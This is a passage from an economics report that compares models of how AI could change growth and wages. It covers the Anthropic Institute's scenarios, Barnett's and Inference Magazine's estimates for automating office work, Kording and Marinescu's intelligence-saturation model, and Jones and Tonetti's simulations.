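The second check varies how quickly cognitive wages fall when demand for cognitive work falls. In the baseline, half of the gap between the actual wage and the wage at which everyone would have a job closes each year. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, cognitive pay falls 42 percent below the no-AI path, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed and GDP is 36.6 percent higher. If wages are so rigid that closing half the gap takes seven years, cognitive pay is 2.8 percent above the no-AI path, unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 24 percent and GDP is 29.2 percent higher. Wage rigidity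 therefore has a large effect on cognitive workers' pay and unemployment but changes the GDP gain by only about seven percentage points, compared with 22 for the supply of capital.

### Why faster research adds so little

Even in the extreme scenario, the larger research budget that comes with a larger economy adds little to the stock of ideas by 2030. It raises the stock's growth rate from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, but the stock is still only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI.

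The main reason is that ideas accumulate slowly, and most of the extra GDP, and so most of the extra research, arrives in the last year or two before 2030. If the research budget stayed at its higher level indefinitely, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but that would take decades. Even then the effect would be modest, because ideas get harder to find and research still depends on physical tasks that AI can't do.

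Korinek and colleagues call the estimate a likely lower bound because, in the model, new ideas make workers more productive but don't help AI take over more tasks or perform them better. Those improvements in AI come only from the inputs chosen for each scenario, so the model can't produce explosive growth through automated research.

The omission is especially awkward for the extreme scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the paper, that scenario would likely require AI that improves itself recursively, with each generation helping to build a better one. The scenario therefore combines extraordinarily fast progress in AI research with almost no additional progress in other fields. Laboratory work and clinical trials need people and equipment, which could explain some of the contrast. At least two outside economists who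 reviewed a draft argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults about the inputs in August 2026. The questions covered when AI would be able to do eight tasks (from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery), how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a different kind of job.

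The typical respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. Running each person's answers through the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent and growth of 5.3 percent a year, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the answers imply growth between 3 and 10 percent. These figures come from the 3,259 people who answered every question, none of whom forecast GDP directly.

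The result depends heavily on how the survey measured AI's abilities. Judging by the list of tasks, the median cognitive worker expects AI to be capable of 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked how much of their own working time would go to tasks AI could do as well as they can, the same group gave a median answer of 27 percent. Using the lower figure, AI could do about 17 percent of all work, which is less than the modest scenario assumes.

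### Criticism from outside the company

In the model, output depends only on what the economy can produce. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that this ignores whether anyone can afford to buy the output. Mass unemployment would normally reduce spending and lead to further job losses. Korinek and colleagues list this effect among their omissions, along with recessions and financial crises. It hardly matters in the modest scenario, but in the extreme one unemployment is higher than at the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and ignoring its effect on spending probably makes the GDP figure too high. Leaving out the extra demand from building data centres has the opposite effect.

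The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. As Nolan reports, Moll thinks such growth would require five things to go right:

- Automation would have to spread much faster than it ever has.
- People would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
- There would have to be enough demand for all the new output.
- No major AI-related cyber incident could damage trust and investment.
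- AI would have to start improving itself through automated research.

The extreme scenario assumes the first of these, with diffusion rising from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years, and implicitly assumes the third and fourth. It doesn't fully require the second, because at an elasticity of 0.5 output still grows by 15 percent a year even though the share of spending on cheap cognitive work falls.

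Moll, who commented on a draft of the paper, has also bet against growth of this kind. Under the terms agreed in August and described in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the other side wins if US GDP per person rises at least 15 percent within a year, measured from its previous peak, before the end of 2033. Moll and a partner staked $240,000 against $60,000, so the bet favors them only if the chance of such growth is below 20 percent. In the extreme scenario, they would lose the bet by the start of 2030.

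People connected with Anthropic also disagree about the outlook. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Jones, a co-author of the scenarios, expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's (2026) summary of his recent article.

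Other critics find the paper too pessimistic about workers. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, argues that much of the move out of cognitive work could happen without anyone changing career, as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. The model allows for little of this because it assigns new workers to the two groups of occupations in proportion to their current size. Tabarrok concedes that retirement and entry would have little effect by 2030. Over ten years they would matter more, raising output as well as reducing unemployment, because people would spend less time between jobs.

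He also used the model's code to extend the scenarios to ten years, and found that the modest scenario is the only one in which labour as a whole would need compensation to be no worse off than without AI. The longer projections assume that robots still don't improve quickly after 2030, which the model's authors were unwilling to assume.

According to Anthropic, reviewers of the draft disagreed about which scenarios to take seriously. Some thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Economic data can't yet settle the matter because the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising, according to Axios' *New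 research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Adoption may be the easiest of the three to track, but the model requires the share of work that firms use AI for, and the usual surveys only count the firms that use it.

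## Two estimates of automating office work: Epoch AI and Inference Magazine

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI does about half of all cognitive work by 2030. Two articles from 2025 consider a larger change, in which AI can do anything a person does on a laptop but no physical work. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much larger the US economy would become, and his preferred case gives growth of more than 25 percent a year for a decade. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* took several inputs from Barnett and used a growth model to project how fast the economy would expand. It expects AI to add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, and probably less than the middle of that range.

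### Barnett's two cases

Barnett applies the CES formula to two inputs, remote workers and everyone else. He sets the starting share of remote work at 34 percent, the share of job tasks that he counts as doable from home. In his model, AI then multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and half of the people it displaces move into physical work.

The cautious case, with σ at 0.5, is easy to check by hand. Unlimited remote work would by itself raise output to 1/0.66, or 1.52 times today's level. Half of the displaced workers make up 17 percent of the workforce, so the share doing physical work rises from 66 to 83 percent. Physical work therefore grows by a factor of 0.83/0.66, or 1.26, and the ceiling rises in proportion. Output ends up at 1.52 × 1.26, about 1.9 times today's level. Barnett rounds this to a doubling, which over a decade means growth of just over 7 percent a year.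 (Without the rounding it is 6.6 percent.)

More than two fifths of that gain depends on displaced workers switching jobs, and Barnett assumes that half of them would. If none did, output would reach 1.5 times today's level, and if all did, 2.3 times. Workers have moved between the two kinds of job before. Peri and Sparber, in *Task Specialization, Immigration, and Wages*, found that when immigrants with little education took manual jobs in the United States, similarly educated natives moved into jobs that rely more on communication. Barnett's scenario would require a much larger move in the opposite direction.

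In the optimistic case σ is 10, so remote and physical work can replace each other almost freely. With the same starting shares, the formula gives output of 31 times today's level if the number of remote workers rises a hundredfold, and about 300 times if it rises a thousandfold. Barnett's "more than 10" is therefore cautious by his own formula, in which about 30 times as many remote workers are enough for a tenfold rise in output. He does not rule out a hundredfold rise.

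The supply of computer chips matters only in the optimistic case, where output rises almost in proportion to the number of digital workers. Barnett estimates that ten billion digital workers would need computing power equivalent to 250 million Nvidia H100 chips running at full capacity, which he considers feasible by the early 2030s. Ten billion is roughly 180 times the number of American workers he counts as remote, out of a workforce of about 160 million.

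The two cases differ only in σ. Barnett prefers the higher value because of what happened to GDP during the pandemic and because of published estimates of how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones.

### What the pandemic can show

US GDP fell by about 9.2 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, while roughly a third of workers moved to working from home. Barnett argues that GDP should have fallen much further if the economy badly needed those people in person. Part of the fall also came from the millions who stopped working, so the move to remote work may have reduced output very little. Fitting the formula to US data gave him a σ of 12.9. He warns that this estimate should be treated with great caution, because the model isn't robust and the data cover only the US since 2008.

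This evidence is limited because most people who went home kept doing the same work. An accountant who starts working from home doesn't replace a bricklayer. Inference Magazine points out that about a third of tasks can be done from home and about a third of workers went home, which is little evidence of whether those tasks could replace the other two thirds. The period was also short. An economy can put off repairs and investment for a few months without losing much output, so evidence from a lockdown understates how much the economy depends on physical work.

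In any case, σ can't be estimated from a fall in GDP of only 9 percent, because the elasticity hardly matters for a change this small, as in Acemoglu's forecast. If remote work had carried on as before in 2020 and in-person work had fallen by 13 percent, then with Barnett's shares GDP would have dropped by 9.0 percent if σ were 0.5 and by 8.6 percent if it were 10.

Barnett anticipates part of the objection. He acknowledges that σ may not be high, and that output may have held up because far more work can be done remotely than anyone had realised. He replies that AI could then automate a larger share of the economy, so the effect would still be very large.

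That reply works for a doubling of output but not for a tenfold rise. If σ is 0.5 and half of the displaced workers switch, output rises tenfold only if remote work makes up 75 percent of the economy. Dingel and Neiman found that jobs people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages, and at that share output would reach 2.6 times today's level. Barnett's own estimate of the remote share is 34 percent. What happened in the pandemic can also be explained more simply, without a high σ or a large remote share. The third of work that could move home did so, and most of the rest continued in person.

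*The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2021) estimates how well full days of work at home replace full days at the office. For occupations that allow both, it finds an elasticity of substitution of 3.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.0 to 6.1. The estimate is based on how much more often people with long commutes worked at home than people in the same occupations and industries with shorter ones.

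Home and office work are therefore imperfect substitutes even within one job. Davis and colleagues suggest that people concentrate better at home but find it easier to start a joint project in the office. Office work and physical work are presumably even harder to substitute for each other, so 3.6 is more plausible as an upper limit for Barnett's σ than as an estimate of it. His fitted value of 12.9 is far outside Davis and colleagues' interval.

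### Skilled and unskilled workers

Barnett's other evidence comes from labour economics. Remote jobs tend to require a degree, so he uses the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers as a stand-in for the elasticity between remote and physical work. He cites a review of 682 estimates that suggests a true value of about 4 after correcting for selective publication. *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024) reports the same average, with a lower bound of 2 and smaller values in developing countries.

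Three years earlier, the same four economists had reached the opposite conclusion from largely the same literature. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021) collected 729 estimates from 76 studies and put the US value between 0.6 and 0.9.

The reversal has to do with how economists estimate σ. A typical study measures how much the pay advantage of skilled workers shrinks when their numbers grow, and the result is 1/σ. If pay hardly responds, 1/σ is close to zero and σ is very large. Both papers concluded that researchers under-report small or insignificant results. The 2021 paper corrected σ itself for this under-reporting, which lowered the average from 1.9 to about 1, and allowing for measurement error lowered it further. The 2024 paper corrected 1/σ instead, which moved 1/σ closer to zero and raised σ to 4.

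The 2024 paper deserves more weight because it is more recent and appeared in a leading journal. But the estimate changed from below 1 to 4 when the same team reworked the same kind of data, so it is weak support for a tenfold expansion of the economy.

A value of 4 might not apply to AI anyway. Inference Magazine argues that skilled workers can replace unskilled ones because they can do unskilled jobs. An employer with too many graduates can ask some of them to drive vans, but software can't drive a van without a machine that counts as a robot here. Skilled and unskilled work also correspond only roughly to cognitive and physical work, since a surgeon is highly skilled and works with her hands. And the studies draw on far smaller changes in the mix of workers than Barnett's hundredfold change, so σ would have to stay constant well beyond the observed range.

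### Evidence for a value below 1

Barnett calls 0.5 a pessimistic lower bound. He takes it from models of food and other goods, reasoning that few things are harder to replace than food. Inference Magazine also uses 0.5, but notes that the paper it comes from seems to measure how spending changes with income, which is a different quantity. Jones and Tonetti's model uses a lower value, 0.3, at which Barnett's cautious calculation gives 1.5 times today's output instead of 1.9.

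Some evidence for low substitution comes from manufacturing. *Estimates of labour demand elasticities and elasticities of substitution* divides firms' employees into four types of occupation and finds that most are complements, meaning that when one type's wage rises, firms also hire fewer of another. This is a closer dependence than a σ below 1 implies. But a whole economy can adapt in more ways than a single firm, because customers can also switch to products that need less physical work.

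Other models assume complementarity without testing it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an economy in which machines perform every physical action and people or AI direct them, and it assumes that these two inputs are complements. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but it provides no evidence on σ.

The best argument for a higher value is that thinking can sometimes remove the need for physical work. Inference Magazine gives the example of a warehouse whose software manages stock so well that the warehouse holds less and workers have less to move. Another example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It made much of the laboratory procedure unnecessary, whereas ten years earlier people would have expected automating that work to require robots that could purify proteins and grow crystals. AI might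 also use a headset to guide an untrained person's hands, although that wouldn't be enough for surgery or playing the violin.

Someone has to find each of these shortcuts, and many physical tasks may not have one. This suggests that σ is higher over decades than over a few years. None of the studies above directly measures the elasticity between cognitive and physical work, and the candidate values differ enough to change the result greatly. The table repeats Barnett's calculation for each value, with 34 percent remote work and half of the displaced workers switching.

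| σ | Origin of the value | Output with 100 times the remote workers | Output with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti's assumption | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | Barnett's cautious case | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | skilled and unskilled US workers, 2021 review | 2.3–4.4 | 2.3–7.3 |
| 1 | dividing line between complements and substitutes | 5.6 | 12 |
| 2 | skilled and unskilled workers, 2024 lower bound | 17 | 132 |
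| 4 | skilled and unskilled workers, 2024 average | 26 | 241 |
| 10 | Barnett's optimistic case | 31 | 303 |

Output is measured as a multiple of today's level. A tenfold rise requires σ to be about 1 or higher, so Barnett doesn't need a value near 10. He does need cognitive work to be a substitute for physical work, or very close to one, and there is little evidence for that. His claim that GDP would roughly double is much safer, provided that enough people change jobs.

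### Inference Magazine's growth model

Inference Magazine ran its model with three combinations of inputs. The resulting growth rates are averages and are in addition to any growth from ordinary technological progress.

| Case | Tasks automated | σ | Cost of an AI agent | Extra growth a year over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic | 35% | 4 | $4 an hour | 19.3% | 16.3% |
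| Realistic upper bound | 30% | 2 | $10 an hour | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Lower bound | 20% | 0.5 | $40 an hour | 3.5% | 0.7% |

The estimates start from Barnett's figure that 34 percent of tasks can be done remotely. Inference Magazine argues that the useful share is smaller, because many remote tasks are worth little without the physical tasks that go with them. A scientist can write a grant proposal at home, but the proposal is worth little if she can't get into the laboratory. Inference Magazine cites a floor of 13 percent, the share of occupations whose main tasks are all remote, but its lowest case uses 20 percent.

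The middle cost, $10 an hour, is a rough estimate of the cost of running o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, continuously. The other two are simply somewhat lower and much higher. At $40, an AI agent costs about as much as an average American employee earns. These inputs quickly became outdated. If the price of a given task halves every six months, as Kording and Marinescu report, $10 falls to about 60 cents in two years. Inference Magazine counters that more capable models may spend much longer reasoning about each task, which would raise the cost again.

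The price of AI matters more when σ is higher. Cheaper AI means more of it, and in Barnett's formula, going from 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers adds almost nothing to output at a σ of 0.5 but multiplies it by almost eight at a σ of 2. An error in the price would therefore change the estimates in the two higher cases far more than in the lowest.

The model also includes capital. Barnett's formula contains only workers, so doubling both kinds of worker always doubles output, as if buildings and equipment kept up automatically. Inference Magazine objects that doctors who get help reading scans will need more scanners before they can do more scans, and that physicists with better simulations will still want particle accelerators to test them. How much this slows growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert,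 Havranek and colleagues, found an average of 0.9 across 121 studies, but only 0.3 after correcting for selective publication and weak methods. Inference Magazine uses 0.3, a value so low that even an enormous increase in AI workers adds little to output until firms invest in more buildings and equipment.

Despite these differences, total growth matches Barnett's two cases. Growth of 12.2 percent a year for twenty years makes an economy ten times larger, and growth of 3.5 percent a year doubles it. Barnett spread the same total growth over ten years, which alone accounts for most of the gap between his 25 percent a year and Inference Magazine's upper bound.

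The lower bound is also a level gain. An extra 0.7 percent a year for a century doubles output, and so does an extra 3.5 percent a year for twenty years, so nearly all of the extra growth comes in the first two decades. A doubling is still more than the ceiling formula allows with these inputs. If AI automates 20 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 1.25 times today's output, or 1.56 times if every displaced worker takes up physical work. Investment may account for some of the difference, but Inference Magazine doesn't explain it.

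### From 12 percent to between 3 and 9

Inference Magazine sets aside its most optimistic case, because it doubts that automating only cognitive work could substitute so well for everything else, and lowers the other two. AI would transform a few industries, such as film, finance and software, much more than the rest, so the Baumol effect would shrink their share of GDP. As people get richer, they also spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and housing (an Engel effect), and productivity in those sectors has grown slowly.

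Over the past few decades, the two effects together have made US growth about a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been. Taking a quarter off 3.5 and 12.2 percent gives 2.6 and 9.2 percent, which is probably how Inference Magazine arrived at its range of 3 to 9 percent.

This adjustment is the weakest step in the estimate. In the lower case it probably double-counts the same effect, because a σ of 0.5 already makes automated work a shrinking part of the economy. The bottom of the range could therefore be too low. In the upper case, an adjustment of a quarter may be too small, which would make the top of the range too high. That figure is based on a period when productivity grew moderately faster in some industries than in others, whereas automating office work would give some industries almost unlimited labour and others very little.

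### Reasons to expect the lower end

Inference Magazine expects growth near the bottom of its range because of obstacles that the model leaves out. Some are technical. In early 2025, firms had to write special software to keep AI models on track, and few people knew how to build it. Inference Magazine expected this problem to fade as AI models improved. It largely has in programming, where agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

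Organisations may change more slowly. Nabeel Qureshi, formerly of the data company Palantir, described 8- to 12-week trial projects in which his team spent almost all their time getting permission to use the client's data, and only the last week building something to show. Inference Magazine remarks that AI might speed up that last week but would not shorten the earlier ones. Doctors and lawyers are well placed to lobby for rules that keep a person involved, and companies need someone to take legal responsibility for what an AI agent does.

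Many office jobs also combine thinking with being present. AI may diagnose illnesses better than a general practitioner, but a consultation includes reassurance, which most people would rather have in person. Inference Magazine therefore expects employees to manage teams of AI agents, in what it calls "a promotion for everyone", and thinks AI will run whole firms in only a minority of industries. In jobs that require a person to be present, the number of people available would still limit output even if AI did most of the thinking.

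Automated research could in principle push growth above the range. Inference Magazine left it out of the model after finding that it made little difference, because most of the benefit was that society could put less effort into research. It also doubts that AI companies could speed up their own research simply by adding digital researchers, because they are short of computing power for experiments and the digital researchers would use some of the same chips. A researcher at Google DeepMind guessed that ten times as much computing power would make his team's progress about five times faster.

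Medical research is short of people and laboratories. The United States employs about 146,000 medical scientists. Running ten times as many experiments would require roughly 1.4 million, as well as new buildings that take a year or two to construct. Better ideas from AI could reduce the number of experiments, but new treatments would still have to pass clinical trials, which for the malaria vaccine took 23 years.

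## Kording and Marinescu's model, in which growth levels off

Inference Magazine's lower bound ends with an economy that has doubled and is growing at its usual rate again. Kording and Marinescu built a model around that pattern, and the Brookings Institution published it in November 2025. In the model, while physical inputs stay the same, each addition of intelligence raises output by less than the last, and total output approaches a limit. They call this intelligence saturation. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording compares it to batting in baseball. A better brain predicts the ball's path more accurately, but some balls are too fast or too far away for the batter's arms.

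### Two sectors

The model divides the economy into a physical sector, which includes any work that requires physical presence, and an intelligence sector. Each sector combines workers with capital, which is buildings and machines in the physical sector and AI in the intelligence sector. In the baseline, the two sectors' outputs are complements.

Three formulas describe this:

P = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L_P^r]^(1/r)

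I = [m^(1−q) × A^q + (1 − m)^(1−q) × L_I^q]^(θ/q)

Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P and I are the outputs of the physical and intelligence sectors, and Y is total output. K is physical capital, and L_P and L_I are the workers in each sector. A is AI capital, meaning effective computing power, which grows with better algorithms as well as more chips. m is the share of intelligence tasks that AI does. The exponents r, q and ρ each equal (σ − 1)/σ, with a separate σ for each formula. Economists call the function nested because the results of the first two formulas feed into the third.

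Workers move freely between the sectors until one more worker would add the same amount to output in either, so everyone earns the same wage. Once AI does all the intelligence tasks, everyone works in the physical sector.

| Parameter | Baseline | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Total labour | 1 | unit of measurement |
| Physical capital, K | 1.38 | 4.6 units per worker, from an earlier growth model, for 30% of workers |
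| σ between machines and workers in the physical sector | 0.6 | US manufacturing |
| Weight on machines in the physical sector, a | 0.70 | chosen to illustrate wages that rise and then fall |
| σ between AI and workers in the intelligence sector | 2.2 | substitution between similar traded goods |
| Returns to scale in the intelligence sector, θ | 0.94 | professional services firms |
| AI capital, A | 9 | set high enough for AI to be abundant |
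| σ between the two sectors | 0.6 | the same manufacturing estimate |
| Weight on the physical sector, τ | 0.20 | chosen to illustrate wages that rise and then fall |

The elasticity of substitution between the sectors matters most, and no one has measured it. Kording and Marinescu borrow an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval of how easily American manufacturers substitute machines for workers. They reason that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like an intelligence input. The analogy is loose because many factory workers do physical work by Kording and Marinescu's own definition, so the estimate partly measures how easily machines replace physical labour.

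The two weights have no empirical source. Kording and Marinescu chose them to produce a particular wage path, so the baseline isn't evidence that wages will follow that path.

### What the simulations show

In the first simulation, AI capital stays at 9 while AI takes over a growing share of the intelligence tasks. In the others, AI takes over all of these tasks within five years, and AI capital doubles every 6 or 24 months during and after that period. Physical capital and the total number of workers stay constant throughout. The multiples below come from putting the baseline values into the three formulas, with AI capital starting at 9. The first simulation has no dates, so the table uses the same five-year schedule for it.

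| AI capital | σ between sectors | Output in year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Wage in year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 0.6 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Doubles every 24 months | 0.6 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 18.0 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Doubles every 24 months | 1.33 | 32 | 143 | 3,200 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 37 |

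All figures are multiples of the level before any automation.

When the sectors are complements, output can't exceed 18.4 times its starting level, however fast AI progresses. If AI capital doubles every six months, output reaches 98 percent of that ceiling by year 5, just as AI takes over the last intelligence tasks. If it doubles every 24 months, output takes until year 20 to get as close. In that slower case, growth averages about 6 percent a year between years 5 and 10 and less than 2 percent over the following decade.

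When the sectors are substitutes, output has no upper limit, and its growth settles at nearly 39 percent a year for as long as AI capital keeps doubling every 24 months.

Kording and Marinescu write that their findings contradict the idea of an economic singularity. Their baseline does rule out endless growth, but the eighteenfold rise in five years before the plateau averages 78 percent a year. That is far above the usual threshold for explosive growth, so those years would look much like a singularity.

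There are good reasons not to treat these multiples as forecasts. The model assumes the five-year schedule, in which all the workers who start in the intelligence sector (82 percent of the workforce in the baseline) move to physical jobs without retraining or unemployment. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that real moves are costly and that their model treats all workers as identical.

Starting from zero automation also inflates the results. Kording and Marinescu estimate, very roughly, that computers had already automated 14 percent of intelligence tasks by 2018. With AI capital at 9, automating that much triples output in the model. Yet they also say that information technology added at most one percentage point a year to growth at its height, which would compound to less than 50 percent over forty years. The ceiling is about 6 times the starting level, instead of 18, when measured from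 14 percent automation.

The ceiling also depends on the weight on the physical sector, which initially earns only 25 percent of income. With σ at 0.6, the ceiling formula for an economy with fixed physical output gives 8 times the starting level. Moving everyone into physical work raises physical output 2.3 times, which raises the ceiling to about 18 times the starting level. The intelligence sector starts with the other 75 percent of income, compared with 28 to 37 percent for cognitive work under the definitions at the start of this report. At those shares, the same formula gives a ceiling of only 1.6 to 2.0 times the starting level, before anyone changes jobs.

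### Why wages rise and then fall

In the simulation with fixed AI capital, wages peak when AI does about 30 percent of the intelligence tasks. *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*, a podcast interview by the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, puts this peak at roughly a third.

Automation has two opposing effects on wages. It raises output, which makes physical workers more valuable, but it also moves more people into physical jobs, where they share a fixed stock of buildings and machines. Marinescu told Penn Today that this is like having more and more drivers for the same number of cars. In the baseline case, wages rise only while output grows faster than the number of physical workers.

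Until wages peak, output grows 3.9 times and the physical workforce 3.3 times, so wages rise by about a third. From then until full automation, output grows by another 47 percent but the physical workforce grows by 68 percent, and wages fall by a fifth, ending about 7 percent above where they started. If AI already did 14 percent of the intelligence tasks by 2018, nearly all of the wage rise has already happened.

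Wages rise throughout if AI capital grows and the sectors are complements, because the additional AI keeps making physical workers more productive. They also rise throughout with fixed AI capital if the weight on the physical sector is 0.35 instead of 0.20.

A higher σ between the sectors raises output but can lower wages during the transition. In the simulation with substitutes, the wage roughly doubles by the time AI does half of the intelligence tasks, then falls by about two fifths by year 5. Output by then is almost three times as high as in the corresponding simulation with complements, but the wage is little more than a third as high. Workers are better off with substitutes only in the long run.

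In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls, and they use this as a test. They cite research by Hampole and colleagues which implies that some physical occupations, such as food preparation, have been losing employment share because firms that don't use AI have grown more slowly than firms that do. By this test, automation should still be raising wages.

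### Slow robotics without an arrival date

The model counts robots as physical capital, with no separate variable for them, and holds physical capital fixed in the main simulations. Kording and Marinescu justify this by arguing that everything else barely changes compared with AI. US capital input grew 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, the labour force grows by less than 1 percent a year, and the fall in robot prices is slowing.

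The robotics lag in this model is therefore a difference in speed, and there is no set date at which robots become able to do physical work. Factories also take time to build. Manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete, according to Körding and Marinescu's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*.

In reality, physical capital grows, and the ceiling would rise with it. If capital grows 3 percent a year, it doubles in about 23 years. In the baseline, doubling capital raises the ceiling by half, so the ceiling would rise 1.8 percent a year. Growth would then level off near the 2 percent usually assumed in US models without AI, instead of at zero, and the economy would stay many times larger than before.

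Even unlimited physical capital would raise the ceiling only to about 90 times the starting level, because the σ of 0.6 inside the physical sector means that no number of machines can fully replace the people who work with them. This describes ovens and forklifts reasonably well, but a robot that could do everything a cook does would be a perfect substitute for the cook. The model therefore assumes that such robots will never exist, which is a stronger assumption than that they will spread slowly.

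### How firm the plateau is

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ. With the other baseline values unchanged, the ceiling is 8 times the starting level at σ = 0.5 and 70 times at σ = 0.7. At σ = 0.9, the highest value Kording and Marinescu try when AI capital is fixed, the ceiling is about three million times the starting level, which would never limit growth in practice. The estimates of related elasticities in the previous section range from below 1 to 4, so they can't show whether there is a plateau at all.

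The weight on the physical sector has a smaller but still large effect. As Kording and Marinescu lower the weight from 0.35 to 0.10, the ceiling rises from 8 to 49 times the starting level.

To support the idea of saturation, Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that additional intelligence brings diminishing returns. Research productivity has been falling by 8 to 10 percent a year across many fields. Cognitive ability is slightly lower among the highest earners than among those just below them. A Danish study found that AI chatbots saved users only about 3 percent of their time.

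This evidence is weaker than it looks, because diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling. When only one input grows, each additional unit of it adds less to output, even at σ = 1.33, where output grows without limit. Like the experiments behind Acemoglu's forecast, the Danish result also covers only AI that assists people.

Benzell argued in the podcast that the historical evidence is against intelligence and physical inputs being complements. If they were, the growing supply of educated workers should have reduced those workers' share of income, but that share rose over the last 50 years. Marinescu replied that capital's share also rose as information technology spread. That is consistent with complements only if the gains went to owners of physical capital, and Benzell questioned whether they were returns to capital at all or simply higher profits.

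Kording and Marinescu say the plateau could disappear if technology gradually turned physical tasks into virtual ones, as when a video call replaces a visit. They treat this as a rise in σ over time, and accept that if σ passed 1, AI could raise output and wages without limit.

### Robots, prices and a change of labels

The most common criticism is that AI would also improve robots. Fradkin objected that sufficiently capable AI would work out how to build robots that learn and even replicate themselves, so it makes little sense to let intelligence go to infinity while holding physical capacity fixed. A reader of Kording's summary argued that robots may already be limited more by intelligence than by hardware, in which case better AI would speed up robotics almost as much as office work.

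Marinescu's answer was mostly about cost. Engineers have been improving industrial machines since the Industrial Revolution, and machine learning has helped, but robots still take materials to build and money to maintain. Manufacturers keep them cheap by designing most of them for a single application. She doubts that robots will be cheaper than people in most jobs in the short to medium run, and says the longer run is harder to predict. This is a reasonable case for a delay of some years but not for a permanent plateau, since a robot that is too expensive in one decade may be affordable in the next.

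The model measures wages in units of output, so cheaper goods already count as higher pay. Another reader mistakenly objected that the model leaves out falling prices, which would let people buy more with lower wages.

Kording and Marinescu propose relabelling the sectors if robots become able to replace people at scale. The physical sector would become the "human domain", containing whatever tasks machines can't do profitably, and the formulas would stay the same. Benzell suggested a similar category, the "humanness sector".

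After the relabelling, the formulas still hold but no longer yield a prediction. Statisticians can at least approximate the category of physical work, whereas the human domain is whatever work remains after each advance in robotics. As the human domain shrinks, the weight on it falls and the ceiling rises. How long growth stays level would then depend on how quickly tasks leave the human domain, which the model does not determine.

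## Jones and Tonetti's simulation of slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti model how quickly tasks pass from people to machines. In their simulations, better machines take over more tasks and raise output, and part of the extra output pays for research that improves the machines again. Korinek and colleagues left out most of this feedback. The feedback makes growth accelerate, but slowly. In the main simulation, income in 2060 is less than a fifth higher than it would be at a constant growth rate.

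The acceleration is slow because Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. They base that value on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates partly reflect firms automating more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Strong complementarity is also consistent with the history of computers. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of private-business income that goes to owners of information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

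### What past automation contributed

Most of the model's numbers come from US data since 1950. Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = b + k × g

Here b is the growth from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources, such as better products. The variable g is how much faster machines improve than people do, and k is capital's share of income, which measures how much of the economy benefits from that difference.

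In this accounting, automating a task adds nothing by itself, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. This holds only if automation is gradual. An AI system that took over a task for a hundredth of the worker's pay would raise output at once, but the simulations include no such jumps.

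To estimate b and g, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks firms had automated, which official statistics don't include. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector, such as fitting windshields in car factories, and then to judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. Across private business, the automated share of tasks rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, firms automated 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

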